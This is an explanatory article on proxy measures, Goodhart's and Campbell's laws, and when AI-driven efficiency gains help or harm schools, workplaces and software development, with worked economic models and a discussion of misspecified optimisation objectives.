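# Proxy objectives in AI-driven optimisation of social systems: when efficiency gains help and when they harm

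## What a proxy is and what an efficiency gain changes

A proxy is a measure that an institution uses in place of an outcome that is hard or slow to observe. That outcome, which is what people want from the institution, is the goal. Research funders want sound knowledge but count papers. Hospitals exist to improve patients' health, but their managers track patient numbers and profit. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, lists goals and their proxies in science, medicine, education, politics and markets, and cites complaints from each field that the proxy has displaced the goal.

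Artificial intelligence (AI) has made many of these measures easier to raise. Software drafts papers, practice exams and job applications in minutes, and reads medical scans in bulk. When a measure rises, progress toward the goal sometimes rises too, but sometimes it stays the same or falls.

### Test scores and learning

A school system's goal might be that pupils can still read a contract or work out a percentage years after they leave. A ministry cannot observe that in time to act on it, so it uses the score on a two-hour standard test as a proxy.

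John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that almost any body with a complicated goal is in the ministry's position. It cannot observe most of what it cares about or foresee everything that will follow from what it rewards. It also has to make choices, such as which school to fund first, and consistent choices imply a single scale even when the goal has many sides. The choice of scale then depends a good deal on convenience. David Manheim's *Building less-flawed metrics* (2023) gives the example of the h-index, which combines how many papers a scientist has published with how often others cite them. Its inventor recommended it partly because anyone could look it up in an existing database.

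Optimisation pressure is how hard somebody pushes the proxy upwards and how many options they try in doing so. A teacher who glances at last year's results applies very little. A ministry that closes the lowest-scoring tenth of its schools every year applies a lot, and so does a company that tries ten thousand versions of a lesson and keeps the one with the best scores. The pressure can work through incentives, when teachers change what they do, or through selection, when low-scoring schools or lessons are removed without anyone changing what they do.

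The effect of this pressure on learning depends on how schools can raise scores, which John and colleagues draw as causal paths. Learning to speak in public serves the goal but doesn't affect the score, while understanding fractions improves both. Learning to spot implausible answers in multiple-choice questions raises only the score. A ministry that rewards scores will get some of the extra teaching of fractions it hopes for, but it also gives schools a reason to teach exam tricks and neglect public speaking. Gaming means raising the proxy through actions that do nothing for the goal or damage it.

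### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known warning about proxies comes from monetary policy. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that Goodhart was not describing flukes. The regularity may be real, but it depends on the institutions in place when the data were collected. When the policy changes, people behave differently and the old relationship breaks down.

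Most people know the law in a later wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The line comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her paper on the auditing of British universities. She took the phrase "Goodhart's law" from Keith Hoskin, who had published much the same idea a year earlier. Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more everybody expects to get one.

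In 1976 Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, wrote that the more a quantitative indicator is used to make social decisions, the harder people will try to falsify it and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was an experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors taught children who had fallen behind and were paid according to the children's gains on a test. The contractors taught the children the answers to questions that would be on the test.

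Goodhart's and Strathern's sentences are about a loss of information, where people can no longer learn from a measure what they used to. Campbell's law also covers damage to the activity being measured. A test can lose much of its value as a guide to learning while pupils learn as much as ever, so evidence of the information loss does not show that the activity has been damaged. Oliver Braganza says in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), an interview about his work with John, that the pressure on a proxy is always there but need not make the proxy useless.

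### Four ways for a proxy and a goal to come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can break the link between a proxy and its goal. They often occur together but call for different remedies.

The regressional mechanism is a simple statistical effect. Suppose a test score is knowledge plus luck, and a school gives a scholarship to the top scorer. The winner probably knows a lot and was probably also lucky, so will tend to do a little worse on a second test. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives the arithmetic for choosing the best of *N* candidates. The winner's expected lead over the average grows in proportion to √(2 ln *N*), and a share ρ² of that lead comes from knowledge, where ρ is the correlation between score and knowledge. With a correlation of 0.8, 64% of the lead is knowledge and 36% is luck, however many pupils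 sit the test. Going from a thousand candidates to a million raises the winner's lead by only about 40%. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this mechanism as unavoidable, since every inexact measure has it. It is also the mildest of the four, because the scholarship still goes to somebody who knows more than average, though by less than the score suggests.

In the extremal mechanism, strong selection reaches a region where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. For example, speed may go with comprehension among ordinary readers, which makes words per minute a fair proxy for reading ability. But a school that selects the very fastest readers may find that it has picked the children who skim. This can happen without cheating or errors in the original data, because those data included few children who read that fast.

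The causal mechanism operates only when someone intervenes. Steele imagines a government that notices a correlation between sales of wedding rings and births a year or so later, and restricts the sale of rings to slow population growth. Couples marry without rings, or have children without marrying. Ring sales had predicted births, but restricting them does not reduce births because rings do not cause births. In Manheim and Garrabrant's school example, a teacher trains general exam technique. Marks on two tests used to be correlated partly because some pupils had better technique than others. Once everyone has it, a mark on one test predicts the other less well, though pupils may be no worse off.

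The adversarial mechanism involves other people pursuing their own goals. In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, afraid of plague, paid for dead rats. To avoid heaps of corpses, they later paid one cent per tail instead. John and colleagues recount that rats without tails then began running about the city, perhaps because residents had let them go to breed, and that some people set up rat farms. When the officials ended the scheme, the farmers released their rats and the rat population surged. The contractors in Texarkana are another example of this mechanism.

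### What "AI makes it more efficient" can mean

An efficiency gain reduces the resources needed to raise the proxy, the goal or both. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI is pushing the marginal cost of measurable work, the cost of doing one more unit of it, close to zero. Measurable work, such as work that counts towards a test result, an invoice or a citation index, is only part of what a school, a hospital or a laboratory does.

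Suppose a tutoring program explains fractions as well as a human tutor does, at a tenth of the price. The program makes learning itself cheaper. Scores go up because pupils know more, so the proxy improves along with the goal.

Suppose instead that the ministry buys the AI and uses it to compare thousands of existing lesson plans by the scores they produce, where its staff used to compare a handful. This makes the ministry better at selecting by its proxy without improving any of the plans. How much pupils benefit depends on how much of the difference in scores between plans reflects learning. The wider search is a real improvement if scores correlate well with learning and the search stays among familiar kinds of plan, but not if it turns up plans that score well because they leak the test.

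Schools and pupils can also buy AI to get better at scoring well on tests. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) model what happens when raising a score becomes cheaper. A statistician publishes a formula that predicts an outcome from people's characteristics, as a lender might do for credit. Each person can inflate a characteristic by an amount *a*. In the simplest version this costs *ca*²/2, so each additional unit costs more than the last. If the formula gives the characteristic a weight β, the person gains β per unit of inflation and stops at *a* = β/*c*, where the next unit would cost more than β. The score then exceeds its honest value by β²/*c*. Halving *c* doubles both this distortion and the total each person spends on manipulation, β²/2*c*.

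The statistician in the model can correct for manipulation if everyone faces the same known cost. Everyone then inflates their score by the same amount, and subtracting that amount makes the predictions as good as they were with honest data. People still manipulate, because anyone who stopped would get a score that is too low. Hennessy and Goodhart call the result an inefficient equilibrium, in which people bear real costs and nobody gains an advantage. The correction also depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs. They cite work by Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik in which people differ and the measurer cannot remove the bias completely. That situation is more likely while some pupils have a good AI tool and others have none.

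One product can make all of these tasks easier. The same chatbot explains algebra to one pupil, writes another's coursework and helps the ministry rank their schools. We therefore learn very little from a claim that AI has made schooling more efficient unless we know which tasks became easier, and for whom.

### Who else is responding

A head teacher who chooses a reading scheme from pilot results is a single decision-maker, and the schemes do not react to her choice. She may choose badly because of luck, an unusual pilot group or a mistaken belief about cause and effect, but no one is working against her. In this setting, making the search easier and wider raises mostly statistical questions.

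When a ministry publishes a funding formula, schools read it and adjust. Hennessy and Goodhart model this setting, in which a measurer (here, the ministry) commits to a rule and the measured parties (the schools) respond to it. The measurer can then respond by giving less weight to whatever is easy to inflate, changing the test or sending inspectors. AI may help either side, and the outcome depends partly on which side it helps more.

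University admission adds competition. The number of places is fixed, so each applicant's effort lowers the chances of the rest. Braganza argues that in any such competitive system the proxy becomes a target for the competitors, whatever its designers intended. Scores then matter only relative to other scores, and John and colleagues expect them to inflate as a result. If preparation software raises every applicant's score by 50 points, the cut-off rises by 50 points and the same people get in. Each applicant had good reason to use the software, but as a group they gain only whatever they learned while preparing.

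Competitors may regret this and still be unable to stop. In Braganza's computer simulation, they sincerely care about the shared goal but also need to do well on the proxy. Because they care about the goal, they don't drift completely into practices that serve only the proxy, as they otherwise would. But competition can still prevent them from pursuing the goal as they would like, a state he calls lock-in.

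The same exam may help a teacher see which topics to repeat, a ministry allocate money, and a university fill its places. An AI tool that is harmless when the exam guides teaching may be wasteful when the exam decides university admission.

### When an efficiency gain does harm

An efficiency gain does harm when the goal ends lower than it was before the gain. Falling short of what a perfect measure would have achieved does not count as harm. Suppose schools adopt AI drilling and the average score rises from 60 to 80, while pupils' knowledge, on a scale the ministry cannot see, rises from 50 to 55. The score has risen four times as much as knowledge and now overstates the schools' improvement, but the drilling has done no harm because pupils know more than they did before. If knowledge had fallen to 45, the drilling would have done harm, even though the ministry would have published the same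 score of 80.

The literature defines "proxy failure" inconsistently. John and colleagues use the term for any divergence between proxy and goal, which includes both versions of the story. In the narrower sense, proxy failure occurs only when pushing the proxy up makes the goal worse, so only the drop to 45 qualifies.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, offer a finer classification, with four possible outcomes for the goal as selection on the proxy becomes stricter. When there is no Goodhart effect, the proxy stays informative and the goal rises to its maximum. In the benign case, the goal still rises to its maximum, even though the correlation between proxy and goal falls to zero among the selected. In the weak case the goal stays below its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) puts the important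 boundary between the weak and strong cases, where further optimisation goes from useless to actively harmful. The strong cases are the ones that support the fear that too much efficiency makes things worse.

The benign case is easy to mistake for harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that it occurs when the goal and the measurement error both follow a normal distribution and the goal varies more than the error. If the two are also independent, with variances *A* for the goal and *B* for the error, then the average goal among those above a high cut-off *m* is roughly *m* × *A*/(*A* + *B*). On a test where the variance of knowledge is three times that of luck, each extra point on the cut-off raises the average knowledge of the pupils above it by about three quarters of a point. The score hardly helps to tell the better pupils from the worse above a very high cut-off, so Strathern's sentence would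 be true of that test, but raising the cut-off would still select pupils who know more on average.

These results describe a limit that no institution reaches. A ministry needs to know the proxy's validity at the margin, which is how much the goal changes when the proxy rises slightly from its current level. That also depends on everything the goal includes. If schools cut music lessons to make time for drilling, and parents wanted music too, then music is an omitted feature, meaning something that matters to the goal but that the test does not measure. A gain in arithmetic from 50 to 55 may then be too small to make up for what the children no longer learn in music.

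## When cheaper effort enlarges whatever the measure already rewards

A school that cuts music to make time for drilling has moved its teachers' effort from one activity to another. Economists study such choices with the multitask model, in which a person divides effort among several activities and is paid according to an imperfect measure of them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduced the model with an American dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected the money to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. In the model, both can happen at once because a bonus affects how much people work and what they work on.

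A new technology fits easily into Holmstrom and Milgrom's framework as a fall in the cost of effort, though they were not writing about AI.

### What the teacher does and what it is worth

Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives a version of the model simple enough to solve by hand. Gibbons and Kaplan (2015), in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, credit it to Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie (1994) and describe it as in the spirit of Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper and a 1992 paper by George Baker.

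A teacher chooses an amount *aᵢ* of each activity *i*. Each unit adds *fᵢ* to the goal and *gᵢ* to the measure, so the goal is Σ *fᵢaᵢ* and the measure is Σ *gᵢaᵢ*. The ministry would like to pay for the goal, but no auditor or court could verify how much of it a teacher had produced, so the ministry pays *b* for each unit of the measure. Activity *i* takes *cᵢaᵢ*²/2 of the teacher's time and trouble, so each extra unit takes more than the one before. Gibbons sets every *cᵢ* to 1, but they must be allowed to differ to show what happens when AI lowers some of them.

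One more unit of activity *i* earns the teacher *bgᵢ* and costs her *cᵢaᵢ*. She carries on until the two are equal, which gives

*aᵢ* = *bgᵢ*/*cᵢ*

This choice does not depend on the goal, since *fᵢ* does not appear in it. Hennessy and Goodhart's formula for inflating a credit score is the special case with a single activity that contributes nothing to the goal.

The teacher's choices add Σ *bfᵢgᵢ*/*cᵢ* to the goal and cost her Σ *b*²*gᵢ*²/2*cᵢ* in effort. The bonus itself only moves money from the ministry to the teacher, so it cancels out. What remains is the net social value:

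Σ (*bfᵢgᵢ* − *b*²*gᵢ*²/2)/*cᵢ*

Costs appear only as divisors, so if AI halves all of them, every kind of effort doubles and so does the net value. In this model, an across-the-board efficiency gain therefore enlarges the existing net benefit or harm, but cannot change a harm into a benefit or the reverse.

### A worked example

Suppose the teacher has two activities, explaining and drilling. A unit of explaining adds 1 to learning and 1 to the score. A unit of drilling also adds 1 to the score but subtracts 0.5 from learning, because pupils get into the habit of guessing at problems they used to work through. In the notation above, *f* = (1, −0.5) and *g* = (1, 1), and drilling counts as gaming.

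With both costs at 1, the net value is 0.5*b* − *b*². It peaks at 0.0625 when the ministry pays a bonus of 0.25 per point, falls to zero at a bonus of 0.5, and reaches −0.5 at a bonus of 1. If both costs halve, the three values become 0.125, zero and −1.

At the highest bonus, the teacher does one unit of each activity. Learning still rises by 0.5, but her effort costs 1. After the fall in costs, learning rises by 1 and her effort costs 2. A ministry that looked only at what pupils know would call this progress, but the loss would fall on exhausted teachers, or on whoever has to pay them enough to stay.

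The results are quite different when AI makes only one of the activities cheaper. The table keeps the bonus at 0.5.

| Costs | Explaining | Drilling | Score | Learning | Cost of effort | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Explaining halved | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | +0.375 |
| Drilling halved | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| Both halved | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

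If explaining takes less effort, the pupils' gain triples. If drilling takes less effort instead, the result is proxy failure, because the gain falls to zero. The score is 1.5 in both cases, so a ministry that sees only scores would probably praise both schools.

The formula also implies that making any single activity that raises the measure cheaper will raise net value when *fᵢ* is greater than *bgᵢ*/2, and lower it otherwise. The teacher increases each activity until the last unit costs as much as it earns in bonus, so the average unit costs half its bonus, and its contribution to the goal has to exceed that cost. An activity that does some good may therefore not be worth making cheaper if its bonus is more than twice its contribution.

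Gibbons describes how the American retailer Sears paid the mechanics in its car-repair shops according to the profits on repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into paying for unnecessary work, California officials prepared to shut the business across the state, and Sears dropped the scheme in 1992. A tool that found real faults faster would have raised repair profits while helping customers, but a tool that wrote more persuasive estimates would also have raised profits and cost customers money. Gibbons contrasts such cases with a company that fitted windscreens and moved its workers from salaries to pay per windscreen. Output rose, partly because people worked harder and partly because the new scheme attracted and kept faster workers. Fitting windscreens is a narrow job that an employer can easily check, and Gibbons doubts that many jobs are like it.

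An AI scribe, a program that drafts a doctor's notes, can make both kinds of activity easier. It can free time for patients and also help doctors document whatever raises the bill. In the worked example, with a bonus of 0.5, the sign of the net value depends entirely on which of the two activities ends up easier.

### What the ministry should do with the bonus

So far the ministry has left the bonus alone. If it knows the costs, it can choose the bonus that makes net value as large as possible:

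*b*\* = Σ(*fᵢgᵢ*/*cᵢ*) / Σ(*gᵢ*²/*cᵢ*)

This ratio is also the measure's validity at the margin, meaning the learning that comes with each extra point, because a slightly higher bonus raises the goal in proportion to the numerator and the score in proportion to the denominator. The best bonus per point equals the value of the learning that comes with that point.

At equal costs the best bonus is 0.25, and it stays there if both costs fall by the same proportion. If only explaining becomes cheaper, the best bonus rises to 0.5 and net value rises from 0.0625 to 0.375. If only drilling becomes cheaper, the best bonus is zero, and the ministry should stop paying for scores. It then loses the 0.0625 that the scheme used to produce but avoids a larger loss. The same test is a usable target while drilling is expensive and a worthless one once drilling is cheap, so research on a test's validity from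 before the arrival of AI may be a poor guide afterwards.

Gibbons distinguishes two reasons for a small bonus, one of which is scale. If software doubles the points produced by an hour of either activity but adds no learning, *g* becomes (2, 2). A bonus of 0.25 then draws out twice as much effort as before, and net value falls from 0.0625 to zero. The ministry can fully reverse this loss by halving the bonus, because only the scale of the points has changed.

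Alignment is harder to repair. Gibbons treats *f* and *g* as arrows, with *f* pointing in the direction that serves the goal, *g* in the direction that raises the measure, and an angle θ between them. When all costs are 1, the best bonus is the length of *f* divided by the length of *g*, multiplied by cos θ. The bonus should therefore be strong when the arrows point in nearly the same direction and zero when they are at right angles. In the school example, the angle starts at about 72 degrees. Halving the cost of drilling widens it to exactly 90 degrees, once the calculation allows for unequal costs. Changing the bonus cannot narrow the angle. Gibbons and Kaplan consider an employer who pays for a new measure closer to the goal, which is worth doing when the improvement in alignment is worth more than the price.

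### Why correlation is a poor guide

A measure is valuable if paying people for it leads them to do valuable things. Gibbons credits Baker with showing that a high correlation between the measure and the goal in past data does not establish this.

The difference arises because scores and learning also depend on things that teachers don't control. In a district where children from richer homes know more and score higher, past records might show a correlation of 0.9 between scores and knowledge, all of it due to home background. If teachers there could raise knowledge only by explaining and scores only by drilling, a bonus for scores would still encourage only drilling. Gibbons's own example is a company whose accounting profits and share price move together because the business cycle drives both. Profits reflect only what managers do for the short run, while the share price also reflects their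 long-run decisions, so paying managers for profits gives them a reason to neglect the long run, however closely profits and share price are correlated.

Rejecting a measure because it correlates weakly with the real goal can also be a mistake. A short test of unfamiliar problems, given to a few pupils drawn by lot, may correlate weakly with a school's real standard because so much depends on who is drawn. It is still a good target if teaching the subject is the only way to raise the expected result. However, teachers who dislike uncertain pay will want compensation if their pay depends on that luck. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) therefore describes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk, and shows how each affects the measure's value in a contract.

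The vendor of an AI system that optimises a measure can usually show from historical records that the measure correlates with the outcome the buyer wants. The buyer also needs to know what the system, or the people using it, will do differently to raise the measure, and whether those changes are worth having.

### What the simple model leaves out

The worked example gives each activity its own separate cost, so a teacher who drills more does not explain any less. Real teachers have a fixed number of hours. Gibbons notes the omission, and Holmstrom and Milgrom put the competition for attention at the centre of their analysis. They take a teacher whose work on basic skills is measurable and whose work on higher-order thinking is not. When the measure is perfectly reliable, their formula for the best bonus reduces to

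*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a little more work on basic skills and on thinking skills. *C*₁₂ is how much harder more work on one makes the other, and *C*₂₂ is how quickly teaching thinking skills gets harder as teachers do more of it. If the two don't interfere, *C*₁₂ is zero and the ministry should pay the full value of basic skills. The more they compete for the same hours, the lower the best bonus. It can fall to zero even when the measure is accurate and basic skills are valuable. If teaching one skill makes the other easier to teach, *C*₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be higher than the value of basic skills alone.

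Holmstrom and Milgrom think this explains why so many contracts contain no performance pay. Homeowners rarely offer a builder a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to measure. A builder who hurries will skimp on care and advice, which the owner cannot measure and may value more. The argument depends on people doing some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume they will, because many people enjoy work up to a point.

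The effect of AI therefore depends a good deal on how teachers are paid. If software halves the time a salaried teacher needs to teach basic skills, she can spend the saved hours on the rest of her job. If she is paid a bonus for test scores, the same software means that each hour spent on tested skills earns her more, so she has a reason to move more hours to them. In the extreme case, she does only the minimum of unmeasured work that the school enforces.

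The model also does not cover contests between rivals, such as university admission, because the teacher's bonus depends on her own pupils' scores regardless of how other schools do.

The model also assumes that harm is proportional to effort, so the tenth hour of drilling does as much damage as the first. This is why making all effort uniformly easier can't turn a net benefit into a net harm, or the reverse. If the damage grew with the square of the hours, doubling all effort would double the benefit from explaining and quadruple the damage from drilling. An arrangement that used to do good could then do harm, even if the bonus and the balance between the two activities stayed the same.

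### More code than software

Software development offers a large test of what happens when AI makes one stage of production much easier than the rest. Programmers record their work in commits, which are bundles of related changes to the code, and researchers and managers often count commits to measure activity. Users eventually get a release, a packaged version of the program. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured both commits and releases for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code.

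The researchers compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from exactly one year earlier, and followed them for 30 weeks. They chose the earlier year because many people who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types; agents that edit code while the programmer watches; and agents that work alone and return a finished proposal.

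Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%. Adding supervised agents brought the cumulative increase to about 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases rose by 30%. Developers with all three kinds of tool produced about 17 times as many lines of code, the measure furthest from a release.

If commits and releases are both indexed to 100 before adoption, they stand at 280 and 130 afterwards. Releases per commit have fallen by more than half. A manager who used the old ratio to forecast releases from commits would predict more than twice the actual number, so the measure has got worse in Strathern's sense. But the developers released more software than before. The widening gap between commits and releases is a reason to recalibrate the measure, but it isn't evidence of harm.

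Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to ship. They fitted a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage below with effort at that stage, and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. An elasticity of zero would mean that code and effort combine only in fixed proportions, while at one or above, unlimited code could raise output without limit. With their fitted values, even an infinite supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only about 59%. Reviewers' scarce attention, which the simple multitask model leaves out, therefore limits the benefit of additional code but doesn't reverse it. The newer agents also take over some of the later steps, so the gap may narrow.

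Part of the rise in code could be padding, since AI agents write wordier programs than people do. That would inflate the number of lines but not the number of releases. A more serious worry is that developers adopt new tools just when they are about to be busy. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro made more commits at first, but the increase soon disappeared. Adopters of Docker, a tool for packaging software that may itself help programmers, settled at 23% more commits, compared with 109% for adopters of the supervised agents.

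The evidence on releases is weaker than the evidence on commits. Most developers had published nothing in the weeks before adoption, so the analysis of releases excluded them. For supervised agents, the pooled increase in releases was 20%, but it was 29% among adopters of Claude Code and close to zero among adopters of GitHub's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex. These groups may also differ in skill.

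A release is also a proxy for useful software. The number of new apps on Apple's store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise. The share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues had no direct measure of quality, and could not tell whether the additional apps were poor or were hard to find among so many others. Their figures also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which can be valuable without appearing in a store.

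## When further optimisation undoes earlier gains

In the linear multitask model, an across-the-board fall in costs can enlarge a benefit or a harm but cannot turn one into the other. In 2022 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, made a bolder claim, which he called the strong version of Goodhart's law. He argued that as an institution keeps pushing a proxy upwards, results on the real goal improve, level off, and then decline until they are worse than if nobody had optimised anything. Greater efficiency takes an institution further along this path, so it can leave people worse off even though every early step helped them.

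Sohl-Dickstein considers the pattern extremely general in machine learning and expects it in social systems too. For example, he links a cash bonus for every scientific publication to incorrect results, collusion between authors and reviewers, and paper mills. He calls such examples "possibly facile", and they rest on an analogy with overfitting.

### Overfitting

A programmer trains software to tell cats from dogs using labelled photographs. The goal is accuracy on new photographs, and the proxy is performance on the training set. At first both improve, because most of what distinguishes cats from dogs in the training set also distinguishes them elsewhere. Later the software fits peculiarities of the training photographs, such as a sofa that appears behind several of the cats. Its training performance keeps improving, while its accuracy on new photographs stalls and then often declines.

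Sohl-Dickstein qualifies the claim with a small experiment, fitting three models to the same ten points. The model with 4 adjustable numbers could not pass through all the points but gave a smooth approximation. The model with 10,000 passed through every point and stayed smooth in between. The model with 10 could only just pass through every point, and only by taking extreme values everywhere else, so its predictions for new points would be very poor. The danger is greatest when an optimiser's power roughly matches the difficulty of the proxy task, and very weak and very strong optimisers may both avoid it. He still thinks it would be a terrible idea to fix institutions by blindly making them better at pursuing the wrong goals.

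The analogy with overfitting leaves out an important case, in which the proxy omits something we care about. Overfitting arises largely because the programmer has too few examples of the right thing, so more photographs usually help. But a ministry that tests arithmetic and also cares about music will learn nothing about music by testing another million pupils. To find out whether the strong version holds for omitted features, we need a model in which the proxy omits some.

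### Limited resources and omitted features

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, provide one. They describe a person giving instructions to a robot, but their argument applies to any optimiser with an incomplete target. It has five premises:

- The world has several features, and people want more of each.
- Resources are limited. Every feature costs something, and only combinations within the budget are feasible.
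- Each feature has a lowest possible value.
- The proxy counts some of the features and omits at least one. It rises with every feature that it counts.
- The optimiser may take any feasible route, but it eventually brings the proxy as high as the budget allows.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a school has maximised its arithmetic score but still gives an hour a week to music. Cancelling that hour would free some resources for arithmetic and raise the score a little, so the score was not at its maximum.

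As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the problem arises because what the proxy measures competes for resources with what it omits. This can happen even if nobody cheats and the test measures arithmetic perfectly.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a platform that recommends content. Its designers want to maximise the sum of four values: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. To represent users' limited attention, the model caps the sum of the squares of these values at 100. The best possible total is 20, with each value at 5. If the platform optimises only for revenue and engagement, and no value can fall below zero, those two end at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.1.

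That result is a loss for a platform that started with a total of 16 but a gain for one that started at 12. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that driving omitted features to their minimum may be optimal, so they add a second theorem to identify when optimisation must do harm.

### When the omitted features matter enough

The second theorem depends on a condition called compactness. For any level of the goal, the set of combinations that the budget allows and that reach at least that level must be closed and bounded. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must either exceed the budget or take the goal below that level. By the theorem, compactness is necessary and sufficient for any incomplete proxy to eventually push the goal below any given level, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough.

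In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because the theorem guarantees harm only when the proviso holds. Music lessons, for example, cannot fall below zero hours, and if a school loses little by cutting them to zero, harm is not guaranteed.

The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every goal whose value has a lower bound. For any such goal, there is some level that every feasible combination of features meets, including combinations with ever less of one feature and ever more of another. The set of combinations that meet this level is therefore unbounded, so it is not compact. But optimising the proxy can still do damage. Neth illustrates this by rescaling an unbounded goal to lie between 0 and 1 while keeping the ranking of outcomes the same. The rescaled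 goal fails the compactness condition, but the optimiser makes the same bad choices.

He proposes two other conditions. One of them, Minimal Balance, holds if every feasible state that is best for the goal has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Fully optimising the proxy then cannot reach a best state, because it drives every omitted feature to its minimum. But a ministry that misses the best state can still leave pupils better off than they were.

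Actual Balance holds if some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Fully optimising the proxy then leaves things worse than they were at the start, which is the strong version of Goodhart's law. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its publication count. Suppose its papers currently have some significance, and no feasible number of insignificant papers would make up for losing it. If the department continues, its research will eventually be worse than it is now.

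Actual Balance is more useful than compactness for judging a particular institution, because people can use facts to argue about whether it holds. They can list what the proxy omits and ask whether they would accept the complete loss of each item for as much of the proxy as the budget could buy. Some parents might give up school music for a large enough gain in arithmetic, but hardly any would give up their children's health. The condition also requires only a ranking of outcomes, so nobody has to quantify how much better one is than another.

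### A worked example of the turning point

Neth's main example has two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. The goal is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x* alone, neither can fall below zero, and the budget is

2*ˣ* + 2*ʸ* ≤ 20

Each additional unit of a feature takes twice the resources of the one before. The best feasible state has about 3.32 units each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. Fully optimising the proxy leads to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty.

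The table shows two optimisers, one starting with 3 units of each feature and the other with 2. An added assumption is that both leave beauty unchanged until the budget runs out, and then reduce it only as much as they must.

| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty, starting from (3, 3) | Goal | Beauty, starting from (2, 2) | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | – | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 | 2 | 5.58 |
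| 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.2 | 0.7 | 4.9 | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

From (3, 3), the goal rises from 6 to about 6.6 while the optimiser uses up spare resources. After that, more happiness means less beauty, and the loss of beauty per unit of happiness keeps growing. At 4 units of happiness, a tiny increase reduces beauty by four times as much, and by the end, by 19 times as much. The last quarter of a unit of happiness takes away two units of beauty. A manager watching the proxy would probably notice only that progress had slowed.

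From (2, 2), the goal rises from 4 to 6 before it falls. This path meets the one from (3, 3) at (4, 2), and both end at the same state, where the goal is 4.25. Neth defines ideal proxy loss as the difference in the goal's value between the best feasible state and the final one, which is about 2.4 for both optimisers. It is also the most that anyone should give up to find out the true goal and pursue it instead. Actual proxy loss is the difference between the starting state and the final one. It is 1.75 from (3, 3), where the goal starts at 6, and −0.25, a small gain, from (2, 2), where Actual Balance fails.

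Whether AI appears to have helped or harmed can depend on the starting point we choose. An institution might begin at (2, 2), move to (4, 2) over many years without AI, and then buy software that finishes optimising the proxy. Over its whole history the goal has risen from 4 to 4.25, so the strong version of Goodhart's law does not apply. But the software did harm, because it lowered the goal from 6 to 4.25. Actual Balance gives the right answer about the software only if we apply it to the institution as it was when the software arrived.

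AI may also enlarge the budget by making happiness and beauty easier to produce. If the budget doubles to 40, full optimisation of the proxy ends at about 5.3, still below the 6 at which the first optimiser started. If it rises above 65, the final state is better than the start, even with no beauty. A very powerful optimiser could escape the strong version of the law in this way, as Sohl-Dickstein suggested. This works here because enough happiness can make up for any lack of beauty. If the goal were *x* multiplied by *y*, no budget would be large enough.

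### Searching among noisy scores

The optimiser in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model changes the world at the expense of features that its objective omits. Many institutions instead use AI to search among things that already exist, such as job candidates, lesson plans or chemical compounds. Choosing a candidate doesn't reduce anyone's abilities, so any loss of earlier gains must come from errors in the scores.

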